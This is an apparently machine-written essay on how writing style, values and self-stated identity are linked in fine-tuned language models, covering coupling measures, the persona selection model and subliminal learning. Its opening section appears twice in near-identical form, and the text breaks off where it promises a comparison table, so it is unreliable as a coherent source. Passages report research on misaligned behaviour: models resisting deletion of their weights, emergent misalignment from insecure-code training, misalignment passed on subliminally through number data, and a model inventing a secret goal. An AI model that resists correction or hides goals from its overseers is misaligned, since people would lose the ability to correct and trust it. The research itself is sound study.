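# Whether persona, writing style and stated identity are coupled in language models

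## What do persona, writing style and stated identity mean, and how is coupling measured?

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. When it responds as a chat assistant, its answers have a recognisable writing style, show a set of values and, if a user asks, describe what is answering. Changing one of these can change another. Researchers trained open models on everyday answers written by Claude, Anthropic's assistant, after removing every example that named a model or a company. Many of those models began answering that they were Claude. Whether this happens generally, and whether values change along with the name, depends on what each term means and what the retrained model is compared with.

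Developers train chat assistants in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting an enormous body of text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting text well requires many abilities. Continuing a worked multiplication requires the method of multiplication, and continuing a forum argument requires some model of the people arguing. The resulting base model can already serve as a crude assistant if a developer gives it a transcript between a user and an "Assistant" and has it continue the Assistant's lines. Post-training then adjusts the weights on such dialogues to make the lines more helpful and accurate. The Assistant is the character who speaks those lines. According to Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, post-training selects this character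 from the many that the model learned in pretraining and refines it.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small, chosen dataset. Most experiments on coupling use a form that needs less computation, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method, which freezes the existing weights and trains small extra matrices beside them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts all 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains two thin matrices totaling about 66,000 numbers and adds their product to the frozen matrix. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, this suits post-training because the datasets are small, so updating every weight of a huge model looks wasteful. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing that work, reports that well-configured LoRA matches full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute.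 However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure, so a side effect under LoRA may not be the same size under full fine-tuning.

A system prompt is text that a developer puts before the conversation, such as "You are Ava, a friendly assistant". It involves no training, and its influence ends when the developer removes it.

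### The traits and their measures

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have one persona, because they respond to each situation in a consistent way. For a chat model, the persona is the character the model speaks as, including its manner, values, beliefs and self-description. Writing style, values and stated identity are therefore parts of a persona, and coupling is how strongly those parts are linked.

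A single score for "persona" would hide that, so *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two. It puts 30 test items to each combination of model, character and method, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scores the answers. One score measures how firmly the model speaks as the character, for instance whether it still answers as Lord Voldemort after a request to step out of any role. The other measures how far its answers to value-laden questions move toward harm. Both scores are sensitive to wording. Replacing leading questions with open ones lowered one measure of in-character rationalisation from 0.94 to 0.55, and another item from 0.80 to zero.

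Writing style means the features of wording, tone, length and formatting by which a reader could recognise a text regardless of its subject. Researchers usually measure it with a classifier, a second model that learns to tell sources apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat assistants, trained a classifier on 10,000 of each and tested it on the rest. It identified the right source 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words of an answer barely lowered the accuracy, which suggests that the classifier relies on vocabulary. But accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the answers, so the classifier must use some of their content too. If such a classifier labels more text "Claude-like", the increase may therefore be partly due to a change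 in what the answers cover. Classifiers also make errors outside the conditions they were trained in. *Beyond Via* (2026), a study of academic abstracts, found that accuracy depended on the prompt used to generate the text and that the classifier fairly often mistook human writing for a model's.

Another method is to score named attributes, which shows what changed in the writing. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Writing Styles of Persona-Assigned LLMs*, Malik, Jiang and Chai (2024) used a tool that scores 768 attributes, such as the use of simple language, and grouped them into eight broad styles. When GPT-3.5-Turbo played a Parisian, its writing scored 0.68 on cheerfulness, compared with 0.24 for real comments from a Paris forum. However, the results depend on which attributes are chosen and how they are grouped.

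Stated identity is what a model says it is when asked, including its name, its maker and whether it is an AI. The term doesn't imply that the model believes what it says. Researchers measure stated identity by asking "who are you?" many times in several wordings and counting the answers. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports both the share of answers that name the true developer and the number of distinct identities claimed. Together, these measures distinguish a model that has settled on a new name from one that gives a different name each time. Such rates apply only to the questions used to measure them. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, hid identity questions inside stories, puzzles and pictures. Across 16 models, the share of conversations in which a model claimed a false identity outright ranged from 0% to 82%. Counting hedged and role-played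 answers too raised the top figure to 96%. Some of these prompts told the model to decode a text and answer by deduction, so some wrong names may be guesses at the answer to a puzzle.

Values are the preferences and refusals a model shows, in what it says and does, on questions of morality, harm or politics. Refusal tests send harmful requests and count how often the model complies. They also need harmless requests that sound harmful, because otherwise a model that refused everything would score perfectly. Minder and colleagues use both sets of requests and add dilemmas with two options. They shuffle the order of the options and compare the probabilities the model assigns to each, so that an evasive written answer cannot spoil the result.

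Opinion questions are easier to run but provide weaker evidence. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared what 25 models reported about their own habits with how people rated samples of their actual answers. The average correlation was .09. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while the raters placed it well above average. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that, for several traits, higher agreement with a statement went with less of the matching behaviour.

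Most of these tests use another model as judge, which is especially risky when measuring coupling. Model judges are known to favour long answers, answers in a certain position and answers like their own. Contreras found that model judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at .87, against .44 for human raters. If fine-tuning makes a model's answers longer and the judge rates them as more caring because of their length, the experimenter will record a change in values when only the style has changed. Having human readers check the ratings, or comparing answers of equal length, partly guards against this. Asking everything in one conversation creates a similar false link, because the model's earlier answers influence its later ones. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that the link between self-report and behaviour on sycophancy, the habit of telling users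 what they want to hear, disappeared when the two tests ran in separate sessions, although a link for honesty remained.

### Coupling as a causal effect

Coupling is the change in one trait that an intervention aimed at another trait causes. To measure it, an experimenter trains one copy of a model to shift trait A and another copy on matched control data, which has the same questions, the same number of examples and the same training settings but lacks the feature under test. Then:

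coupling from A to B = (mean of B after training on A − mean of B after control training) ÷ (mean of A after training on A − mean of A after control training)

The top line is the side effect and the bottom line is the dose. Here is a case in which every number is invented:

| Training (invented figures) | Answers classed as Claude-style | Identity answers that name Claude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2% |
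| Human-written answers (control) | 10% | 16% |
| Claude's answers, names removed | 60% | 36% |
| Identity questions answered with the model's own name (control) | 10% | 2% |
| Identity questions answered with "Claude" | 13% | 92% |

Training on Claude's answers raises the identity rate by 20 points over its control (36 − 16) and the style rate by 50 (60 − 10). The coupling from style to identity is therefore 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4, or four points of identity for every ten points of style. Comparing with the untrained model instead would have put the side effect on identity at 34 points, but 14 of those come from training on question-and-answer text of any kind.

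Published work often lacks this control. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned models on statements about what "I" refers to and measured every effect against the same model before fine-tuning. Models that had learned to identify with their weight file became 45 points more likely to reject a plan to delete it. Some of that increase could in principle come from fine-tuning itself. Hao and Ho partly addressed this by training other copies to identify with other things, such as a goal or a running process. If fine-tuning raised resistance in general, it would also have risen for attributes a copy had not learned to identify with, but 14 of those 20 changes were decreases.

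Dividing by the dose has a precedent in *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), which used prompts to push personality traits up or down and divided each change in another trait by the change achieved in the target trait. It then compared these ratios with the slopes that link the same traits in 25,914 people. It rightly left out one case in which the target trait had not moved enough, because a ratio with a denominator near zero can take almost any value. The ratio also depends on the scales, so a result such as four points of identity per ten of style is meaningful only if the classifier and questions used to measure them are reported too. The ratio does not show that style itself produced the new name. Claude's answers differ from human ones in content as well, so the ratio would isolate the effect of style only if the training changed identity through style alone. Because two copies of a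 model can differ by chance, the experimenter should repeat the training several times; asking the same copy more questions does not reveal that variation.

The last two rows of the table show the reverse direction. Training on the name shifts identity by 90 points and style by 3, a coupling of about 0.03. The two directions can differ because a page of distinctive prose may be good evidence of who wrote it, while a few lines that give a name carry little information about how to write a recipe. Coupling therefore needs a separate figure for each direction. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports its results this way for steering, which strengthens a pattern in a model's internal numbers without retraining it. Its matrix has one entry for each ordered pair of behaviours, and a behaviour counts as a source only if steering it shifts its own score.

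Berczi and colleagues found that many of their models took on a character's identity with little change in values, but none changed values without taking on the identity. The relation looks one-way, but I would be wary of assuming that it always holds.

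## What do persona, writing style and stated identity mean, and how is coupling measured?

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. As a chat assistant, it has a recognisable writing style, shows a set of values and, if asked, says what it is. Changing one of these can change another. Researchers trained open models on everyday answers written by Claude, Anthropic's assistant, after removing every example that named a model or a company. Many of those models began to say they were Claude. How general this effect is, and whether the models also adopt Claude's values, depends on how each term is defined and what the retrained model is compared with.

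Developers train chat assistants in two stages. In pretraining, they run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the text better. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that continuing a worked multiplication requires the method of multiplication, and continuing a forum argument requires some model of the people arguing. The result of pretraining, called a base model, can already serve as a crude assistant if a developer gives it a transcript between a user and an "Assistant" and has it continue the Assistant's lines. Post-training then adjusts the weights on such dialogues to make those lines more helpful and accurate. The Assistant is the character who speaks them, and according to the persona selection model, post-training selects and refines this character from among the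 many learned in pretraining.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small, chosen dataset. Most experiments on coupling use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method, which freezes the existing weights and trains small extra matrices beside them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts all 16.8 million weights, while LoRA at rank 8 trains two thin matrices with about 66,000 weights in total and adds their product to the frozen matrix. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* explains that LoRA suits post-training because the datasets are small, so updating every weight of a huge model looks wasteful. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing that work, reports that well-configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning at about 67% of the compute. However, Shuttleworth,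 Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure, so a side effect under LoRA may not be the same size under full fine-tuning.

A system prompt is text that a developer puts before the conversation, such as "You are Ava, a friendly assistant". It involves no training, and its influence ends when the developer removes it.

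### The traits and their measures

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, because they respond to each situation in a consistent way. For a chat model, the persona is the character the model speaks as, including its manner, values, beliefs and self-description. Writing style, values and stated identity are then parts of a persona, and coupling is how strongly those parts are linked.

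*Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two scores for persona, because a single score would hide differences between them. The researchers put 30 test items to each combination of model, character and method, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scores the answers. The first score measures how firmly the model speaks as the character, for instance whether it still answers as Lord Voldemort after a request to step out of any role. The second measures how far its answers to value-laden questions move toward harm. The results are sensitive to wording. When the researchers replaced leading questions with open ones, one measure of in-character rationalisation fell from 0.94 to 0.55, and another item fell from 0.80 to zero.

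Writing style means the wording, tone, length and formatting by which a reader could recognise a text regardless of its subject. Researchers usually measure it with a classifier, a second model trained to tell sources apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat assistants, trained a classifier on 10,000 from each and tested it on the rest. It identified the right source 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words of an answer barely lowered the accuracy, which suggests that the classifier relies on vocabulary. But accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the answers, so the classifier must be using some of their content too. If such a classifier rates more of a model's answers as "Claude-like", the reason may therefore be partly a change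 in what the answers cover. *Beyond Via* (2026) tested classifiers on academic abstracts and found that they fairly often mistook human writing for a model's, and that their accuracy depended on the prompt used to generate the text.

An alternative is to score named attributes, which shows what changed in the writing. *An Empirical Analysis of the Writing Styles of Persona-Assigned LLMs* (Malik, Jiang and Chai, 2024) used a tool with 768 attributes, such as the use of simple language, and grouped them into eight broad styles. GPT-3.5-Turbo, in the role of a Parisian, scored 0.68 on cheerfulness, compared with 0.24 for real comments from a Paris forum. However, the result depends on which attributes are included and how they are grouped.

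Stated identity is what a model says when asked about its name, its maker or whether it is an AI. The term implies nothing about what the model believes. Researchers ask "who are you?" repeatedly in several wordings and count the answers. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measures both the share of answers that name the true developer and the number of distinct identities claimed. Together, these distinguish a model that has settled on a new name from one that gives a different name each time. Such results apply only to the questions asked. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid identity questions inside stories, unrelated questions and pictures. The share of conversations in which a model claimed a false identity outright ranged from 0% to 82% across 16 models. Counting hedged and role-played answers too raised the top figure to 96%. Some of these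 prompts told the model to decode a text and deduce the answer, so a wrong name may sometimes be a guess at the puzzle's answer.

A model's values are the preferences and refusals it shows, in what it says and does, on questions of right, harm or politics. Refusal tests measure how often the model complies with harmful requests. They also need harmless requests that sound harmful, because otherwise a model that refused everything would score perfectly. Minder and colleagues use both kinds of request and add dilemmas with two options. For the dilemmas, they shuffle the order of the options and compare the probabilities the model assigns to each, because its written answer could be evasive.

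Opinion questions are easier to run but provide weaker evidence. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared 25 models' self-reported habits with human ratings of samples of their answers. The average correlation was .09. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's self-report placed it slightly below average in guardedness, while the raters placed it well above average. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that, for several traits, a model's stronger agreement with a statement was associated with less of the matching behaviour.

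Most of these tests use another model as judge, which is especially risky when measuring coupling. Earlier work has shown that model judges favour long answers, answers in a certain position and answers like their own. In Contreras's data, judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at .87, against .44 for human raters. If fine-tuning makes a model's answers longer and the judge then rates them as more caring, the experimenter will record a change in values when only the style has changed. Using human readers or comparing answers of equal length partly guards against this. Asking everything in one conversation creates a similar false link, because the model's earlier answers influence its later ones. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that the link between self-report and behaviour on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) disappeared when the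 two tests ran in separate sessions, although a link for honesty remained.

### Coupling as a causal effect

Coupling is the change in one trait that an intervention aimed at another trait causes. To measure it, an experimenter trains one copy of a model to shift trait A and another copy on matched control data, which has the same questions, the same number of examples and the same training settings but lacks the feature under test. Then:

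coupling from A to B = (mean of B after training on A − mean of B after control training) ÷ (mean of A after training on A − mean of A after control training)

The top line is the side effect and the bottom line is the dose. Here is a case in which every number is invented:

| Training (invented figures) | Answers classed as Claude-style | Identity answers that name Claude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2% |
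| Human-written answers (control) | 10% | 16% |
| Claude's answers, names removed | 60% | 36% |
| Identity questions answered with the model's own name (control) | 10% | 2% |
| Identity questions answered with "Claude" | 13% | 92% |

Training on Claude's answers raises the identity rate by 20 points over its control (36 − 16) and the style rate by 50 (60 − 10). The coupling from style to identity is therefore 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4, or four points of Claude identity for every ten points of added Claude style. A comparison with the untrained model would show a 34-point increase in identity rate, but training on human-written answers also produces 14 of those points.

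Published work does not always have such a control. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned models on statements about what "I" refers to and compared each one with the same model before fine-tuning. Models trained to identify with their weight file became 45 points more likely to reject a plan to delete it. Some of that increase could in principle come from fine-tuning itself. The study partly addresses this by training other copies to identify with other things, such as a goal or a running process. If fine-tuning raised resistance in general, scores on attributes outside a copy's own training would have risen too, but 14 of those 20 changes were decreases.

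Dividing by the dose has a precedent in *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), which used prompts to raise or lower a target personality trait and divided the change in each other trait by the change in the target. It then compared these ratios with the slopes that link the same traits in 25,914 people. The analysis rightly left out one case in which the target trait had not moved enough, because a ratio with a denominator near zero can take almost any value. The ratio also depends on the scales used, so a result such as four points of identity per ten points of style can be interpreted only alongside the classifier and questions that produced it. The ratio does not show that style itself produced the new name. Claude's answers also differ from human ones in content, and the ratio would isolate the effect of style only if the training changed identity through style alone. Two training runs on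 the same data can differ by chance, so the experimenter should repeat the training several times; asking the same copy more questions does not reveal that variation.

The last two rows of the table show the reverse experiment. Training on the name shifts identity by 90 points and style by 3, a coupling of about 0.03. The two directions can differ because a page of prose in a distinctive style may be good evidence of who wrote it, while a name carries little information about how to write a recipe. Coupling therefore needs a separate figure for each direction. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports such figures for steering, which strengthens a pattern in a model's internal numbers without retraining it. Its results form a matrix with one entry for each ordered pair of behaviours, and a behaviour counts as a source only if steering first shifts its own score.

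Berczi and colleagues found an apparent one-way relation between identity and values. Many of their models took on a character's identity with little change in values, and none changed values without taking on the identity. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they tried to install a character in every set-up and never tried to change values alone. The measure also builds in some of the relation, since one of the six components of the value score counts only if the model speaks in the character's voice.

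Comparing existing assistants cannot replace the experiment. Across commercial products, style and name match almost perfectly, so an assistant that writes like Claude usually identifies itself as Claude. But Anthropic trains both, and they would match just as well if neither influenced the other. A model's self-description can also agree with its behaviour simply because both resemble those of other models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) scored one model's predictions about itself against another model's behaviour and found that models' self-descriptions are largely generic.

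### Separation on request and separation under training

A developer can test whether a model keeps traits apart when asked by writing an instruction that changes one trait and checking what else changes. This leaves the weights unchanged, so whether training on one trait affects the others is a separate question. When Sun and colleagues told four open models to keep their answers under 100 words, or to use plain text without formatting, the models complied, but the classifier still identified the source model 93.0% and 91.4% of the time, respectively, compared with 96.3% without the instruction. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from one-word answers. With the made-up Ava persona in the system prompt, and 31 questions asked four times each, it still picked the right model out of 94 in 91% of cases, so a model that takes a new name on request evidently keeps many of its other habits.

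The way a persona is prompted can also affect the model's behavior. Berczi and colleagues show that GPT-4.1 called itself Voldemort both after a set of biographical examples in its prompt and after a two-sentence system prompt. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, it refused after the biographical examples but gave advice in character after the system prompt.

A model's ability to change one trait on request does not carry over to training. An instruction specifies which trait to change, whereas a training example combines wording, content and attitude, and training adjusts whatever makes the whole example more likely. A model might therefore correctly follow the instruction "write like Claude but give your own name", yet call itself Claude after fine-tuning on Claude's answers, when no instruction is present. Conversely, a model that keeps its name however much it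 is trained on prose from other sources may be poor at imitating a style on request. Instructions can also affect what a model learns when they appear in the training prompts. Training a model to write insecure code can make it broadly harmful, but Marks and colleagues report that this does not happen if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code.

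## Why would predicting text tie these traits together?

Fine-tuning on answers that never mention Claude can lead a model to call itself Claude, so something must connect those answers with the name. Pretraining may create that connection. *llms roleplay characters*, an introductory blog post, gives the example of a moisturizer review that opens with the writer saying she has used the product for six weeks and her skin used to feel tight and flaky. To finish the review well, you need a picture of the person writing it, and that picture also affects what you would expect her to write on other subjects.

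### Guessing the author

At each word, pretraining penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, so the penalty is small when that probability was high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the posts on a forum come from retired British engineers and half from American students. The engineers use "whilst" in 40% of their posts and the students in 2%. When asked what they do, 90% of the engineers mention that they are retired, and none of the students do.

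Before reading a post, the best forecast that its author will claim to be retired is 45%. If the post contains "whilst", the chance that an engineer wrote it rises from 50% to 95% (0.40 ÷ 0.42), and the forecast of a retired author rises to 86%. When the author does turn out to be retired, the penalty for that forecast is 0.22 bits instead of 1.15. The word has nothing to do with employment. It improves the forecast only because it is a clue to the author, and the calculation has this general form:

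P(next words | text so far) = sum over authors of P(author | text so far) × P(next words | author, text so far)

Any clue about who wrote a text changes the probability the model assigns to each possible author, and so changes its predictions for every trait on which those authors differ. This links style, opinions and self-description because they vary together across the people who wrote the training text. The link is only as strong as that correlation. If "whilst" helped distinguish engineers from students but both groups held the same views on football, the word would not change the model's prediction of those views.

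A model could link each of 100 stylistic clues directly to each of 100 other traits, but that would take 10,000 links. If it used the clues to guess the kind of author, and that guess to predict the other traits, it would need about 200 links for each kind of author. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested whether a small network trained only on text would learn to infer the author. The training data were 10,000 artificial articles of ten statements each. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. The network was not told who had written which article. A simple classifier identified the type of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state at the fifth statement.

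That is probably about as well as any method could do. If the two sets are equally large and have nothing in common, an author who believes everything has a 1 in 16 chance of drawing all five statements from the same set, which makes the article indistinguishable from one by an A or B author. These articles make up 1 in 48 of the total, so the highest accuracy possible is about 98%. Andreas also set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, and 89% of its output then fitted an A author, so the network's estimate of the author type affects what it writes.

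The authors in this encyclopedia differ only in their beliefs, so the experiment provides no evidence about style or names. Andreas also describes an experiment on 82 million Amazon reviews, in which a network trained without the star ratings developed a single unit that distinguished good ratings from bad with 92% accuracy. Predicting real text requires more than this. A model that has just written that rutabagas are sentient has to work out what else someone who believes this would argue, although hardly anyone in its training text does. Models often fail at this kind of consistency. In another of Andreas's examples, a version of GPT-3 wrote that someone had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then added that she always made it for them in childhood.

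### From authors to characters

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chat model as playing a role, but they warn that the comparison with an actor is misleading. An actor studies one character in advance, while the model keeps open every character that fits the conversation so far. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model answers without having settled on an object. Each answer only has to fit the earlier ones, so if the player gives up and then regenerates the final reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. A name, a tone or a refusal early in a chat works like one of those answers. It rules out some characters, which makes the other traits of those characters less likely too.

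Shanahan and colleagues take part of this picture from janus, a pseudonymous writer who in 2022 described the model as a simulator and its characters as simulacra. On this view, the simulator has no goals of its own, so a model that expresses opposite values in two conversations may be playing two different characters.

In one reader's summary, *the void* (2025), by another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, argues that the Assistant started out as a highly underspecified character, and that what people wrote about language models then filled in part of it. A model has to infer more about a character that is thinly described. In an example from Marks and colleagues, they began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged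 this goal, but making paperclips is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues bring these ideas together in their persona selection model. It treats the characters learned in pretraining as a probability distribution, which includes competing hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training examples act as evidence. Training on an answer to a prompt raises the probability of the hypotheses under which the Assistant would give that answer and lowers the probability of the others. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the wording of a conversation still affect which version of the Assistant appears. On this view, one can predict the finished product's behaviour mainly by asking what the Assistant would do.

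Marks and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the Assistant fully explains a chat model's behavior. They accept that post-training can teach new skills. For instance, no character in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's syntax for operating software tools, so the model has to learn that the Assistant knows it. They don't assume that there is a single coherent Assistant that behaves the same way everywhere, or that the model always stays in character. Their account also allows the simulation to be poor. If the model cannot count the letters in "strawberry", the Assistant will get the count wrong too.

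Under this account, one can predict the effect of a training example by asking, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character in other respects. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model could then answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, saying, for example, that the United States had 38 states.

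A name can also lead a model to write in a particular way. Other researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German. It had learned the connection from those statements, without seeing an example of Pangolin responding in German.

Two replies can serve the same purpose but imply different characters. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its system prompt private. It could train the model to say it doesn't know of any system prompt, or to decline openly to discuss it. Either reply keeps the prompt private, but a character who falsely claims not to know is a liar, so Marks and colleagues expect training on the first reply to make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere.

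However, the question often has more than one reasonable answer. Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment, the broad harmfulness that can follow training on insecure code, by arguing that someone who plants security flaws is probably malicious, subversive or sarcastic. But careless programmers also write a lot of insecure code. If the model had only become careless, a supporter of this account could have counted that as a success too. A supporter could fairly reply that the planted flaws look deliberate, and that the account requires only that the model become more malicious than it was before training. Still, Marks and colleagues mostly apply the account to results that were already known, and a prediction made in advance would support it much more.

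### A worked update

The persona selection model implies that many weak clues can add up. Suppose that a model has learned to expect an AI assistant to be GPT, OpenAI's model, fifteen times as often as Claude, and ignore all other assistants. How lopsided these odds really are depends partly on how often each name occurs in the training text. A developer now fine-tunes the model on answers that Claude wrote. Each answer is only slightly characteristic, in that Claude is 1.1 times as likely as GPT to have written it. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by that factor once per answer:

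odds of Claude to GPT after n answers = (1 ÷ 15) × 1.1ⁿ

| Answers seen (all figures invented) | Odds of Claude to GPT | Probability of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 to 1 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.17 to 1 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.45 to 1 | 31% |
| 29 | 1.06 to 1 | 51% |
| 40 | 3.0 to 1 | 75% |
| 80 | 137 to 1 | 99% |

A single answer is weak evidence, but forty of them raise the odds from 1:15 to about 3:1. Fine-tuning datasets often contain thousands of answers.

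Real training differs from this calculation in ways that can make the shift smaller or larger. The formula treats every answer as independent evidence, but answers from one source share habits. If Claude starts most of its answers the same way, the tenth such opening adds little to the first nine. If the forty answers carried no more information than ten independent ones, the probability of Claude would rise only to 15%.

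Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, moves them in whatever direction makes the training answers more likely, by a step size that the developer chooses. It does not compute Bayes's rule either. A statistician would learn nothing new from rereading the same forty answers, but the weights move again on every pass. If three passes each counted in full as new evidence, the odds would reach about 6,200 to 1. Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning simply conditions a model on new evidence. They cite small models that seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning, which re-weighting existing characters would not explain.

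The training answers could also fit a third possibility, an assistant from another maker that happens to write like Claude. That hypothesis predicts the answers just as well as "Claude" does. If the answers contain no names or other hints of origin, they cannot change the odds between the two, so the outcome depends on how plausible each was before fine-tuning. A model whose pretraining text contained many Claude-like assistants under other names should therefore learn the style but be slower to learn the name. A model that learns a style thoroughly and keeps its own name does not by itself refute the persona selection model.

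### Subliminal learning

Traits could also become linked without any inference about an author. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a teacher model to love owls and had it generate number sequences. They kept only outputs in a strict numerical format and fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model, on them. The student's preference for owls rose substantially, although the fine-tuning data contained only numbers. The method also worked for other animals, trees and misalignment, and with code or worked mathematics in place of the numbers. Neither the researchers nor the language models they used as classifiers could reliably find the trait in the data.

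The effect depended on the weights the two models started from. A teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano passed its trait to a student built on GPT-4.1 nano but not to one built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, and Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that OpenAI probably trained both from the same saved weights. They also prove that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student toward the teacher.

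A simplified version of the argument shows why the subject of the data doesn't matter. The original model has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + d, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For an input x, the teacher's output differs from the original model's by about Jd, where J records how strongly each output number responds to each weight. The student starts at θ and takes one step to reduce the squared difference, which changes its weights by a small positive multiple of JᵀJd. The dot product of this step with d is a positive multiple of dᵀJᵀJd, which is the squared length of Jd and so can't be negative. The step therefore never points away from d, whether x is about owls or numbers. If the student starts from other weights, its J differs from the teacher's and the argument fails. The argument also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because a teacher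 that gets its trait from a prompt still has its original weights.

Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. Transfer grew by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma and 1.3 in Meta's Llama, which suggests that it depends on incidental features of the weights rather than on anything a reader could find in the text. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that transfer peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It could also disappear when the model was trained with a system prompt and tested without one. These results don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only the direction of one tiny step, not the size of a trait after thousands of larger ones. But they do make it doubtful that subliminal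 learning is a general explanation of coupling.

Finding that training also changes related traits would not identify the cause either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that traits transfer in clusters, and that similar traits increase together early in training before their effects diverge. A student model could therefore seem to have learned a whole character when it had learned only a group of related traits.

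### The easier solution

Another explanation, which doesn't involve an author or a teacher, is that training data rarely determine how far a change should extend. A model trained on Claude's answers without names could fit them by writing like Claude under its old name, or by taking on Claude's name too. Gradient descent may reach the broader change simply because it is easier to find.

A toy model with three weights, all starting at zero, shows how. The weight w affects both style and name, s affects only style, and n affects only the name:

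Claude style = 2w + s

Claude name = 2w + n

Training pushes the style score to 1 and doesn't target the name score. The style score responds twice as strongly to w as to s, so gradient descent changes w twice as fast and stops at w = 0.4 and s = 0.2. By then, the name score has risen to 0.8. The narrow solution, w = 0 and s = 1, fits the data equally well, but the weights would have to move more than twice as far to reach it.

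It is hard to establish whether real models behave like this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task to look for solutions that did less broad damage. They found no strong runs that did less damage with a similar or lower training loss. This fits the idea that the broad solution is easier, although varying the schedule explores only some of the possible routes. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) found, on a synthetic dataset, that misbehaviour spread further from tasks the well-behaved model had learned well than from tasks it had learned poorly. Well-learned tasks may share more of the model's internal computation, which would support the idea that the broad solution is easier. But a wrong answer to an easy question also looks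 more deliberate than a wrong answer to a hard one, so the same pattern would appear if the model were inferring character from the answers.

The two views partly overlap. Marks and colleagues argue that training reuses characters because they are already there, much as evolution adapted one forelimb skeleton to different uses across the vertebrates. This would make a persona the easy solution. The views differ over which traits should move together. If the model infers a character, these are the traits that go together in the people and characters it has read about, but if only ease matters, they can be any traits that depend on the same weights, even ones that never occur together in a person.

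### Observations that would tell them apart

The table shows what each explanation predicts when a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's answers with all names removed. The predictions assume that the student gives the teacher's name as its own in the unmodified experiment.

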